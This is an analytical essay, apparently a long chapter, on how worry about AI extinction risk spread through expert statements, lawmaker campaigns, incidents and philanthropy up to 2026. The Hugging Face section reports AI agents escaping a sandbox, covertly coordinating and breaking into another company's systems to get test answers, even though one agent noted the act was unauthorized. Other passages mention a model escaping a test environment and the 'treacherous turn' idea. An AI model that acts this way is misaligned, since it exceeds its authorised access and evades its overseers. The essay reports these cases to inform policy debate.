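Two months later, the heads of the leading companies signed a one-sentence statement that used the word "extinction". It was the most useful of the five for raising the subject with politicians, because it was short and came from people nobody could call enemies of technology. But it didn't commit them to any policy, and those company heads did not sign the October 2025 statement that called for a ban.

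In July 2026 the companies came back to support a milder request, *Pacing the Frontier*. Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist signed it, and both companies endorsed it. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said they wanted only the option of a pause, not a pause itself. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi argues that the wording was deliberately vague so that people could sign without accepting any particular view of the danger. Soares complained that the request was still "softpedaling".

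Company heads have therefore been readiest to support statements that ask little of their companies. The July letter made it easier to say that a leading AI company might need to slow down. At about the same time, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He was reacting to the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI had disclosed a week before the letter, so he might have said this without the letter.

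The signature counts are a rough test of whether employees had been hiding their views. *Pacing the Frontier* had 1,134 signatures on the day it came out (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026), an increase of 17% in five days. If thousands of employees had only been waiting to see that their colleagues agreed, publication should have brought in many more. But the organisers had gathered over a thousand names before they published, so employees who were waiting for colleagues' support may already have found it inside the companies and signed.

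### Uptake in Westminster

ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, took the extinction warning directly to lawmakers. It began in Britain in late 2024 with no contacts in Parliament. At the time, only one sitting legislator anywhere, the US congressman Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on extinction risk from AI, according to lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*.

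The group's staff met lawmakers one at a time, explained the risk and asked them to sign a short text. The text began by noting that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads had called for extinction risk to be a global priority, a reference to the statement of May 2023. It then warned that superintelligence would compromise national and global security, and asked the government to keep its promise to regulate the most powerful AI systems. Lawmakers could sign the text without personally claiming that extinction was likely.

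In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez, who gave most of the briefings, recalls that staffers and MPs who saw a draft said nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". By February 2026, more than 100 lawmakers from several parties had signed, including members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Digital Watch's *UK lawmakers push for binding rules on advanced AI* reported that former defence and AI ministers supported the campaign. The staffers and MPs had evidently misjudged their colleagues. This is the best sign so far of pluralistic ignorance about AI, though it rests on a handful of people's predictions.

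García Martínez found the first few supporters the hardest to get, because none of their colleagues had taken the risk before them. Support then rose steadily with the number of briefings until she had about 40 or 50 supporters. After that, it grew faster as supporters introduced her to other lawmakers. This pattern matches how crowds behave in Granovetter's threshold model.

The success rate of the meetings also rose. About one in three lawmakers had agreed to sign when the group published ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* in May 2025. By May 2026, lgonza put the overall rate at 48.5%, over more than 160 meetings. If both figures count meetings in the same way, the later meetings alone must have succeeded about 60% of the time:

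(160 × 0.485 − 70 × 0.333) / (160 − 70) = 0.60

Social proof is only one possible reason. The staff had also become better at explaining the problem, and people introduced by a colleague are probably more sympathetic to begin with. García Martínez also credits faster progress in AI and the spread of sexualised deepfakes, which made MPs doubt existing laws.

By 5 May 2026, 125 lawmakers had signed. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Lords and the Commons, where they made up about 7% of MPs. lgonza compared the campaign with eight others and judged it among the fastest. ControlAI recruited about 94 lawmakers a year with roughly three advisers, against about 45 a year for Zero Hour, a climate campaign. The comparison comes from members of a group that works with ControlAI, as they disclose, and the campaigns asked for different things. It also includes a warning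 for ControlAI, which had won only about five to ten of its supporters through emails from the public to MPs. By contrast, about 200,000 people wrote to their MPs for Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, which won 412 signatures on a parliamentary motion and then a binding climate law.

ControlAI has shown that lawmakers will take up a specialist argument without much public pressure. The lack of pressure may also explain why ministers can turn these lawmakers down. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back a ban on superintelligence in September 2026, and the government replied that a ban was not the right approach.

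### Sanders and Cruz

In the United States, the tone changed more suddenly. On 12 August 2026, Salon published *Bernie Sanders' AI warnings are being ignored in the Senate* (2026). A month later, three days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quoted a House Democrat who wanted to "act with urgency".

Sanders, a left-wing senator from Vermont, had been warning about AI for some time and was by then working on a bill to pause its development, so his reaction was little evidence that anything had changed. The reaction of Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, was better evidence. He had argued that regulation would "set the U.S. behind China", and MIRI recounts that on his podcast in early 2025 he rather dismissively raised the idea of killer robots with Elon Musk. When Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" in September 2026,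 Republicans had no reason to suspect him of wanting more regulation.

Other politicians joined in. Mark Kelly, a Democratic senator, said that Washington needed to wake up, and Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican congresswoman, asked for a special session on AI. But President Trump said he wasn't worried about extinction, only about losing the AI race, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic研究员警告“AI灭绝人类”后，美议员呼吁政府拿出行动* (2026). So Republican voters received opposite cues from the president and a leading senator in the same week.

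### Whether the experts deserve trust

Some people suspect that AI companies warn about extinction to make their products sound powerful, or to get rules that only large companies can afford to follow. Stauffer (2026) raised this suspicion in *Real Threat or PR Stunt?*, which appeared on a conservative blog two days after Coxon resigned. A participant in the online discussion *Is the AI doomsday narrative the product of a big tech* thought Altman's record was consistent with using the risk to attract funding and then playing it down when safety became expensive. The same participant doubted that most people who warn about AI do this.

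It is reasonable to suspect that executives' warnings about AI are marketing, and a lawmaker could ignore all of them. She would still have the warnings of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited researchers in the field, neither of whom runs a company that sells chatbots. Coxon gave up shares when he left. Marketing also can't easily explain why employees would ask a government to help slow their own industry, although a slowdown that bound every company would hurt each one less than stopping alone.

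Officials may not hear much from independent experts. Aaronson and Moreno (*Lost in Translation*, 2025) argue that governments tend to rely on academics and business leaders who developed or invested in AI and often have a direct interest in how it is regulated. In meetings about AI with ministers at Britain's technology department, lgonza counted 8.7 industry voices for each voice from outside industry.

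Self-selection is a more serious problem, because the people who sign a statement are the ones who agree with it. On the evening of its release, *Pacing the Frontier* had signatures from about 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, according to figures that thezvi reproduces. That is 4% of the three workforces combined. Those who didn't sign may have disagreed, feared for their careers or never seen the letter, so anywhere from 4% to nearly all of the staff could have shared the signatories' concern.

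Surveys are better evidence of how common a view is. Ananya Karanam of University College London, who helped to analyse thousands of written answers from AI researchers, reports that only 3% were most worried about long-term existential risk. But the question was about their greatest worry, and someone can put misinformation first and still fear extinction. The median respondent in the 2023 survey of AI researchers put the chance of extinction at 5%, which makes it unlikely but is still a very high risk for something that would kill everyone. A lawmaker can fairly conclude from the statements and surveys together that many serious experts are worried, but not that most expect a catastrophe.

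### When the parties divide

Elite cues can also turn people against an idea. In Zaller's model, attentive people learn which side their own party has taken and reject messages from the other side. In a hypothetical case, one party's leaders endorse a warning and the other party's leaders mock it. Among voters who pay little attention, 20% in each party hear the warning. Of those who hear it, 80% in the first party and 70% in the second accept it, so 16% and 14% change their minds. Among the most attentive voters, 90% in each party hear it. Of those, 80% in the first party but only 10% in the second accept it, so 72% and 9% change their minds. The gap between the parties is 2 points among inattentive voters and 63 points among the most attentive.

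American opinion on climate change developed in much this way. In the late 1990s, Republicans and Democrats were about equally likely to tell Gallup that global warming had already begun. By 2008, the share of Democrats who said so was more than 30 points higher than the share of Republicans. Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula, who studied decades of news coverage, linked growing Republican doubt more to messages from Democratic politicians than to denial by Republican ones. If they are right, a prominent Democrat or a left-wing independent such as Sanders could put Republicans off an idea just by championing it.

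AI hasn't divided people to this extent. The gap between the parties on whether AI is moving too fast ranged from about 5 to 22 points in the 2026 polls. Clearer Thinking, which runs online psychology studies, found that demographics explained only 8% of the variation in how much people worried about AI. In Britain, García Martínez noticed that a lawmaker's background, such as experience of computing or environmental policy, affected meetings more than party did. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), a study of attitudes to EU rules, found that support for legal requirements depended largely on whether people thought existing rules were adequate, not just on partisan cues.

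Democrats and Republicans also held similar views on climate change before their parties took sides, so their agreement on AI risk may not last. Campaigners can try to delay a split by recruiting well-known people from both parties, as the organisers of the October 2025 statement did with Bannon and Rice. Pollsters could watch for early signs of a split by comparing Democrats and Republicans who follow politics closely, because on Zaller's account the gap should widen among them first.

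## How incidents make a risk believable

Expert warnings persuade only people who trust the experts, but an incident can also persuade people who don't, because they can judge it partly for themselves. The political scientist John Kingdon used the term "focusing event" in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) for a crisis or disaster that makes officials notice a problem. He thought such an event seldom puts an issue on the agenda by itself. It usually strengthens a worry that people already have, or is one of several similar events.

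Thomas Birkland, who studied oil spills, earthquakes and hurricanes in the 1990s, defined focusing events more exactly. In his definition, a focusing event is sudden and fairly rare. It does harm or shows that greater harm is possible, and the harm affects a particular place or group. The public and officials learn of it at about the same time, so officials can't agree beforehand on how to describe it.

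Birkland found that the political response to a disaster depended largely on whether organised groups were ready to explain the event. After American earthquakes, scientists and engineers argued for better preparation. No comparable group existed for hurricanes, and Congress mostly discussed relief for the victims.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face reported that an AI agent had broken into its systems. The company reconstructed the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible. It had been testing how well they could hack, with some of their usual safeguards switched off, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. The models got out, worked out that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test, and broke in to get them.

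OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gave a fuller account on 26 August. Many agents were working on separate tasks and were not supposed to communicate, but they found a way to leave one another messages and began to divide up the work. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198. At least one agent noted in its reasoning that the intrusion was "arguably unauthorized", but the agents went ahead. The answers they were looking for would not have improved their scores.

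The agents obtained a limited amount of Hugging Face's private data. An OpenAI team had noticed some of the messages and unauthorised internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't realise how serious this was.

The incident resembles Nick Bostrom's example of a superintelligence that kills the person who gave it a mathematical problem. In both cases, a system pursues a narrow goal in a way nobody intended. The break-in is good evidence that this can happen in practice, but much weaker evidence that such a system could overpower humanity, since security staff stopped the agents within about ten days.

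OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". An article in Lawfare argued that the company's apology "doubles as an advertisement", because it presented the models as too capable to contain. That may fairly describe OpenAI's tone, but Hugging Face had reported the break-in before OpenAI admitted responsibility. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, also investigated the models' behaviour and published their own report.

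### How officials and the public reacted

Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, called for mandatory safety testing within a day of OpenAI's announcement, as Kahn and Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*. In the conservative Washington Examiner, the opinion piece *Hugging Face hack shows why we shouldn’t trust AI* granted that "AI doomers" had a point in asking for more oversight. On 3 August, the leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked Sam Altman for a briefing. The same day, 15 Republican state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records, according to the essay *What Makes a Warning Shot?* (2026).

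On 10 September, Republican senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation, and Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies more information about its models. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) links both actions to the break-in and to Jacob Coxon's resignation two days earlier. The letters of 3 August are therefore better evidence of the effect of the break-in alone.

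It is harder to tell how the public reacted. About eight in ten adults in AP-NORC's September poll thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, as Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. Both polls came out weeks after Coxon's thread, so they can't isolate the incident's effect. The Existential Risk Observatory found a rise in awareness in August, but its previous survey was in December, so that comparison can't isolate the effect either.

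Some earlier incidents did more damage than the July break-in but got less attention. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* describes an attacker who used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and February 2026 and stole hundreds of millions of records. In April, Anthropic disclosed deep inside a 244-page document that its Mythos model had escaped a test environment and posted on public web pages. The essay suggests that the July break-in got more attention because it made a better story and OpenAI itself stressed its importance.

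This is plausible, but the incidents also differed in substance. A person directed the attacks in Mexico, so people could see them as ordinary crime with better tools. Nobody told Mythos to post on the web, but it didn't break into another company. The Hugging Face incident had a victim but no human attacker.

Mythos's hacking abilities had already alarmed American national security officials in the spring. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor, told Kahn and Forlini that the break-in might not lead to regulation by itself, but it followed several other "wake-up moments". Kingdon would have expected an incident to work this way.

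### What changed in the focus groups

The research firm Engagious was testing messages about AI risk when the details of the break-in came out. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports the results. In these tests, conservative and liberal men and women turned a dial as they listened to show how they felt about each part of a message.

In the first round, on 28 and 29 July, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In the second round, on 13 and 20 August, Engagious replaced the warnings with a simple account of the Hugging Face break-in. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reported a "sizable persuasive effect" and concluded that the new message worked with both liberal and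 conservative men and women.

A likely reason is that when a company head gives a warning, people have to decide whether he is sincere, and many suspect him of marketing. An account of something that has already happened requires less trust, although people still have to believe whoever tells it. Participants in the second round also brought up films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Terminator*. Trippenbach and colleagues had worried that such films make AI takeover seem like something from a superhero story. In these groups, the films seem to have helped people understand a real event.

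Focus groups are good for discovering how a message might work, because participants explain their reactions. They can't show how large the effect would be among the public. The groups are small, the participants hear one another's opinions, and nobody selects them to represent the country. Suppose that each round had 40 people. Even if they were a random sample, a difference between the rounds would have to exceed about 22 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance:

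1.96 × √(0.25 / 40 + 0.25 / 40) = 0.22

Engagious also made other changes to the script besides adding the break-in. It replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which had done badly, with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which did much better. It also acknowledged in the second script that the danger sounded like science fiction, which may have disarmed sceptics. The two scripts were used at different times, and more news about AI had come out by August. To measure the effect of the incident, researchers would have to randomly assign people to two scripts that differed only in the passage about the break-in.

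The incident may have had little effect on support for regulation, even if it had a large effect on belief. Participants in the first round already supported all six policies that Engagious tested, including mandatory incident reports and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The incident seems to have led conservatives to take the risk seriously, rather than to support rules they had previously opposed.

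### Searches after the chatbot suicides

Search data allow a rough comparison between incidents and expert statements. In figures collected by Trippenbach and colleagues, the statement of May 2023 produced only a very low peak in searches for "AI extinction". Searches for "AI suicide" rose after news coverage of three people who had died by suicide after using chatbots. The coverage was of a Belgian man in April 2023, 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III in October 2024, and 16-year-old Adam Raine in August 2025.

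Searches for "AI regulation" rose after the coverage of Raine's death but not after the coverage of Setzer's, so a shocking incident doesn't automatically make people think about laws. Both families sued, so lawsuits can't explain the difference. Raine had used ChatGPT, which was far more popular than the service Setzer used, and the earlier cases may have made people see Raine's death as part of a pattern.

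Trippenbach and colleagues think these stories affected people because any parent can imagine losing a child. This makes it hard to tell how much of the effect came from the incidents and how much from their subject, since people might respond more to a warning about children than to one about extinction even if experts gave both. They also caution that searches are volatile and don't predict lasting engagement. The Hugging Face break-in would make a fairer comparison with the 2023 statement, because both concern AI that people can't control, but the search data end in September 2025.

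### Will a warning shot lead to regulation?

Some people who worry about extinction expect a smaller disaster or near miss to make governments act. The argument has four premises:

1. A warning shot will come before any catastrophe, early enough for people to respond.
2. People will recognise it as evidence of the greater danger.
3. Officials will then want to act.
4. They will adopt rules that reduce the danger before it is too late.

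The break-in at Hugging Face makes it easier to believe that there will be warning shots, but not that each one will be followed by another. The essay *Warning shots* (2026) points out that a single AI incident could kill everyone. An AI capable of that might also avoid doing anything alarming until it was ready, as in Bostrom's "treacherous turn".

People may not recognize an incident as a warning about AI. Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, argues that people need to know in advance what an event would mean. In *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry* (2025), she imagines an AI that causes thousands of deaths in intensive care units. Hospitals would first blame power cuts or faulty software, and much of the public would have lost interest by the time investigators found the cause. A reply to Elmore quotes the writer Gwern, who objects that a warning shot is "a conclusion,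 not a fact or observation". If nothing terrible happens, people will disagree about whether the incident was a narrow escape or proof that the danger was exaggerated.

People drew different lessons from the Hugging Face break-in. Casar wanted mandatory testing. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wanted defenders to have AI models without restrictions, because his company had turned to a Chinese model when American ones refused to help analyse the attack. Both men recognised the danger, but a government could hardly satisfy both.

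*Preparing for a warning shot* claims more modestly that an incident lets politicians discuss rules that previously looked infeasible. The letters and investigations of August and September fit this claim. Two earlier cases show that getting from discussion to effective rules is harder.

On 28 March 1979, a cooling failure and operators' mistakes caused a partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. It released very little radiation and caused no immediate deaths, but about 140,000 people left the area. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had opened 12 days before the accident. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its rules on training and emergency planning, and the industry set up its own inspection body before the end of the year.

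All four premises held at Three Mile Island, at least for this kind of accident. But the United States already had a nuclear regulator with legal powers, and critics had been campaigning for years. Orders for new plants had also stopped before the accident, so it can't have caused the halt. No federal agency had comparable powers over AI in July 2026. Trump's June executive order invited companies to submit models for testing, but explicitly ruled out using the order to create mandatory licensing.

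Covid-19 is the main example on the other side. In *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (2022), Nate Soares pointed out that the pandemic had killed tens of millions of people without leading to a global ban on gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Few people profit from this research, while AI companies have enormous sums at stake, so he expected AI to be harder to regulate. One reply to Soares added that Congress had dropped $30 billion in funding for pandemic preparedness. Others thought he was generalising from one case and mentioned the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001.

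Covid-19 is a poor test of whether people respond to a clear warning about laboratories, because scientists still disagree about whether the virus came from one. Even so, the suspicion of a laboratory origin eventually had political effects. The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate* describes how the pandemic ended scientists' control of the dispute, and in May 2025 Trump ordered new restrictions on gain-of-function research. Soares was therefore too pessimistic about whether governments would act at all. But the restrictions came five years after the pandemic began and applied to only one country's funding. A response that slow and narrow would be little help against a fast-moving danger that many countries could create.

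The two cases suggest that an AI incident is most likely to produce rules that someone has already worked out and an existing body can enforce. Rules on incident reporting are a good candidate. By the end of July, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) had used the break-in to argue for better information-sharing requirements. Still, ABC News notes that even narrow attempts to regulate technology have failed in Congress, where a bipartisan bill on children's online safety has repeatedly stalled.

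Companies can respond faster than legislatures. One reply to Soares in 2022 suggested that a warning shot might persuade AI companies to slow down without any policy change. In September 2026, after another agent got around its internet restrictions, OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Pauses Training Of Its Most Capable Models* (2026). The company planned to use the pause to check new network controls and run more safety tests, and it could decide for itself when to resume.

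## What funders pay for

Incidents have more political effect when organised groups are ready to explain them, and somebody has to pay those groups' staff. Sociologists call the theory behind this resource mobilisation, and its best-known statement is McCarthy and Zald's *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements* (1977). Earlier scholars had explained the success or failure of movements largely by how many people a problem angered, according to AcaWiki's *Resource mobilization and social movements*. McCarthy and Zald replied that there are always plenty of angry people, and that money, staff and organisation decide which grievances become movements. They were especially interested in "conscience constituents", who give money although they would gain nothing personally if the movement won. Donors who fear extinction don't fit this description neatly, because they expect to be among the victims.

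The theory could explain why many Americans worried about AI for years but few acted, since they had hardly any organisations to join. The main objection is that people also mobilise without funding when a threat arrives suddenly. Edward Walsh, who studied the towns around Three Mile Island after the 1979 accident, called such threats "suddenly imposed grievances". Residents who had taken little interest in nuclear power before the accident joined protest groups after it. Many opponents of data centres resemble those residents, since a developer's plan seems to have done more than foundation funding to prompt them to act.

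One version of the theory can accommodate these cases. The Encyclopedia of Religion and Society distinguishes a model in which outside elites supply the money and leadership from one in which local people supply what the movement needs. Local resources can include a church hall or a long email list. But extinction risk isn't tied to a particular neighbourhood or planning hearing, so work on it has relied much more on outside sponsors.

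### Where the money came from

The first funders were a few private donors, according to Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*. These donors supported small groups such as MIRI and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute. MIRI's lead donor was the investor Peter Thiel. Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced him to the founders of DeepMind, and Thiel became that company's first investor, so the same small circle was paying for both warnings about advanced AI and an attempt to build it.

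Larger gifts followed:

- **January 2015:** Elon Musk gives the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research on keeping AI safe and beneficial.
- **2021:** Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gives the same institute cryptocurrency valued at about $665 million.
- **October 2025:** ten American foundations launch Humanity AI and promise $500 million over five years, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI commits $500 million to build a people-centered future for AI*.
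- **October 2026:** Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, if its stockholders approve.

The largest regular funder is Coefficient Giving, which dropped the name Open Philanthropy in November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It spent about $46 million on AI safety in 2023, according to Longterm Wiki. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people seeking grants, gives these figures for the five largest funders it lists:

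| Funder | AI safety grants in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |

Many of these figures are guesses. Longview's 2026 figure, for example, is double what it had reported by June. Some money is also counted twice, because funders give to one another. Still, the growth is much too large for these problems to explain.

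Humanity AI has different priorities. Its members support the arts, labour, democracy, education and security. *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers' Influence* (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2025) presented it as a counterweight to the industry's money. It has started slowly, with a first round of grants in May 2026 that came to $18 million, according to *Ten Foundations, $500 Million, One Pooled Fund* (Cummings, 2026).

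Anthropic's promise is far larger than all of these. *From Carnegie to Claude* (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026) reports that the 5% stake could be worth around $100 billion at the $2 trillion valuation investors were considering before the company went public. Anthropic has ruled out using the fund for lobbying or political giving but has said little about what it will support (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026, *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*). Its seven founders have separately pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which would be nearly $80 billion, but the pledge is voluntary and revocable according to the company's filing (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*).

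Much of this money may go to malaria nets or animal welfare. The amount also depends on the share price. In March, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* valued the same founders' pledge at about $38 billion, so its value doubled in seven months without anyone promising more. TNW argues that independent scrutiny of AI is coming to depend on the valuations of AI companies. If so, the budgets of people who warn about AI will be largest during a boom and could collapse if the industry does.

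### What a grant buys

Grants pay for work at almost every step between an idea and a law, starting with research jobs. The Future of Humanity Institute employed Bostrom while he wrote *Superintelligence*, which drew on ideas that people there and at MIRI had discussed for more than a decade. Such jobs can now cost funders a lot. In November 2025 Coefficient Giving gave $36 million to Redwood Research, one of the two groups that later investigated the Hugging Face break-in, according to Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*.

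Books need authors with time to write and people to promote the result. MIRI, which is funded by donations, provided both for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Funding journalism costs less. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism gives early-career reporters a stipend of up to $70,000 and places them in a newsroom for nine months, according to *Fund AI Journalism That Holds Power Accountable*. It also offers grants of $1,000 to $20,000 for single pieces of reporting on subjects that include AI companies, jobs and the military (Roush, 2026, *Tarbell Center offering grants for AI reporting*). Tarbell's donors have included Coefficient Giving and the Future of Life Institute. Tarbell publishes Transformer, which reports on AI safety funding and discloses that it depends on such funding itself.

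Other grants place people near lawmakers. In 2022, Open Philanthropy paid for 15 fellows to work on AI or biosecurity policy in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Open Philanthropy also funded at the start, now runs a similar programme. At later stages of the process, donors pay for opinion polls, message tests such as those Engagious ran, and campaigners such as ControlAI's three or so parliamentary advisers.

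A small request shows what such work costs. Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, asked for $52,750 on Manifund, a website where people apply for grants in public. It wanted to find out which messages about AI lead people to sign a petition or join a campaign. The budget had three parts:

- $36,825 (70%) for a lead researcher's salary for six months
- $13,175 (25%) to recruit about 1,600 survey participants in the United States and Britain
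- $2,750 (5%) for a workshop, a policy briefing and conferences

The participants were to be divided among eight versions of the survey in each country. If 1,600 was the total for both, each version would have had only 100 people per country. The difference between two versions would then have had to exceed about 14 percentage points to stand out from chance:

1.96 × √(0.25 / 100 + 0.25 / 100) = 0.14

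This is a coarse test, and the obvious use for extra money would have been to recruit more participants. The lab later ran a larger trial in Britain, with 3,467 adults.

Redwood's grant would have paid for more than 680 such requests. Campos and Schiff describe the movement against extreme AI risks as an elite-led project with little in common with mass movements such as environmentalism, and the budgets fit that description. According to Transformer, Holly Elmore of PauseAI US has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group because the funder serves Anthropic's interests. A funder might also decline because it thinks protests are ineffective or likely to turn politicians away. Whatever the reason, the big donors mostly paid for research and expertise, and unsurprisingly got more of those than of public engagement.

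### Does attention bring money, or money attention?

Public attention and funding can increase each other. Social Change Lab justified its grant request with polls showing that majorities worry about AI but don't act. With the grant, it planned to advise at least two campaign groups and brief at least five large funders. If it succeeded, better campaigns would attract more attention, and the funders would have new reasons to give.

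Redwood followed the same loop at a larger scale. Donors helped start the group years before most people had heard of AI agents. When agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI needed outside experts, and Redwood was available. Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving, then told Smith that the organization's early bets on AI safety "look quite prescient". This is a good argument for having funded Redwood, and it will probably also help Berger attract new donors.

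Public attention to AI risk came before Musk's $10 million gift in 2015. He announced it within days of that January's open letter, after a year of public warnings that included his own. But small donors had already been supporting Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's work for years, and their money helped to produce the argument that caught his attention.

The order in 2023 was different. The institute had Buterin's gift well before it called for a pause that March, and the first Open Philanthropy fellows had reached Washington the previous year. The groups that used the wave of attention were therefore already in place. They didn't start it, however. ChatGPT did, and no safety funder planned that, although Open Philanthropy had been an early backer of OpenAI, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*

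The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been among the field's biggest donors, and groups that had counted on his grants lost them. Concern about AI still jumped in Pew's next survey. Donors can't have been necessary for that jump, though they may have influenced what people heard once they were paying attention.

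After 2023, funding again rose after public attention did. Coefficient Giving's spending on AI safety grew to almost nine times its 2023 level in two years, if the two figures count the same things. Some of that growth had other causes, since its total giving rose by more than 50% in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

### The charge that concern is manufactured

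In November 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, claimed that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had spent $1 billion turning Americans against AI. Roytburg (2025) reports in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* that Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has mapped hundreds of groups concerned with AI risk and traced much of their money to a few donors. She describes the movement as top-down. Sacks also pointed to polls in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI would do more good than harm.

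The donors and the sums are largely real, but the $1 billion figure is a misleading measure of how much was spent on persuasion. In a post included in the link collection *Test Information Space*, Weiss-Blatt reaches totals of about $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion by adding the Future of Life Institute's $665 million to two earlier counts. Roughly half of the money is therefore a single gift to one institute, which is not the same as spending on publicity. Much of the rest paid for technical research that few members of the public will read. The comparison with China is also weak evidence, because the two countries differ in press freedom, recent economic growth and much else besides donors.

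Politico found in 2023 that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen fellows who worked on AI policy (Lazzaro, 2023, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*). Some worked for the three senators closest to Chuck Schumer's effort to write AI rules. A fellow in another senator's office had come straight from OpenAI. Critics feared that the fellows would steer Congress towards distant dangers and away from rules that would restrict companies sooner.

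Lazzaro goes too far in describing this influence as covert. A 1970 law allows nonprofits to pay such salaries, and Open Philanthropy had named its first fellows on its website. A source close to Horizon told the Washington Examiner that its fellows held a wide range of views, and some have published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI (Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*). Horizon says it takes no policy positions. But fellows can influence policy without instructions, because a fellow who is the only AI specialist in a senator's office helps decide which papers the senator reads.

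The dispute over journalists is similar. In late 2025 NBC News reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against nonprofits that criticised it. OpenAI complained that a Tarbell fellow had written the story and that one of the nonprofits, the Future of Life Institute, helped fund Tarbell. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) reports that NBC then added a disclosure. Tarbell replied that it never directs coverage, and Coefficient Giving said it has no part in editorial decisions. Tani found that fellows had published real scoops, some positive about AI and some critical of Anthropic, but he still advised editors to be careful.

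OpenAI doesn't appear to have shown that the story was wrong. How Tarbell chooses its fellows matters more, since a donor who helps decide who becomes a reporter can influence coverage without touching an article. Tarbell says it selects for "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment", according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. It used to say that its ideal applicants were concerned about the risks of advanced AI. Its 2026 call, *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open*, asks for people "thinking deeply about the implications", which sceptics of those risks could also claim to do.

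Interested parties also pay for polls, but readers can check the questions. Even in the September 2026 poll for Alex Bores's organisation, AI ranked last among voters' concerns, a result that a sponsor trying to manufacture concern would be unlikely to publish.

### What industry spends

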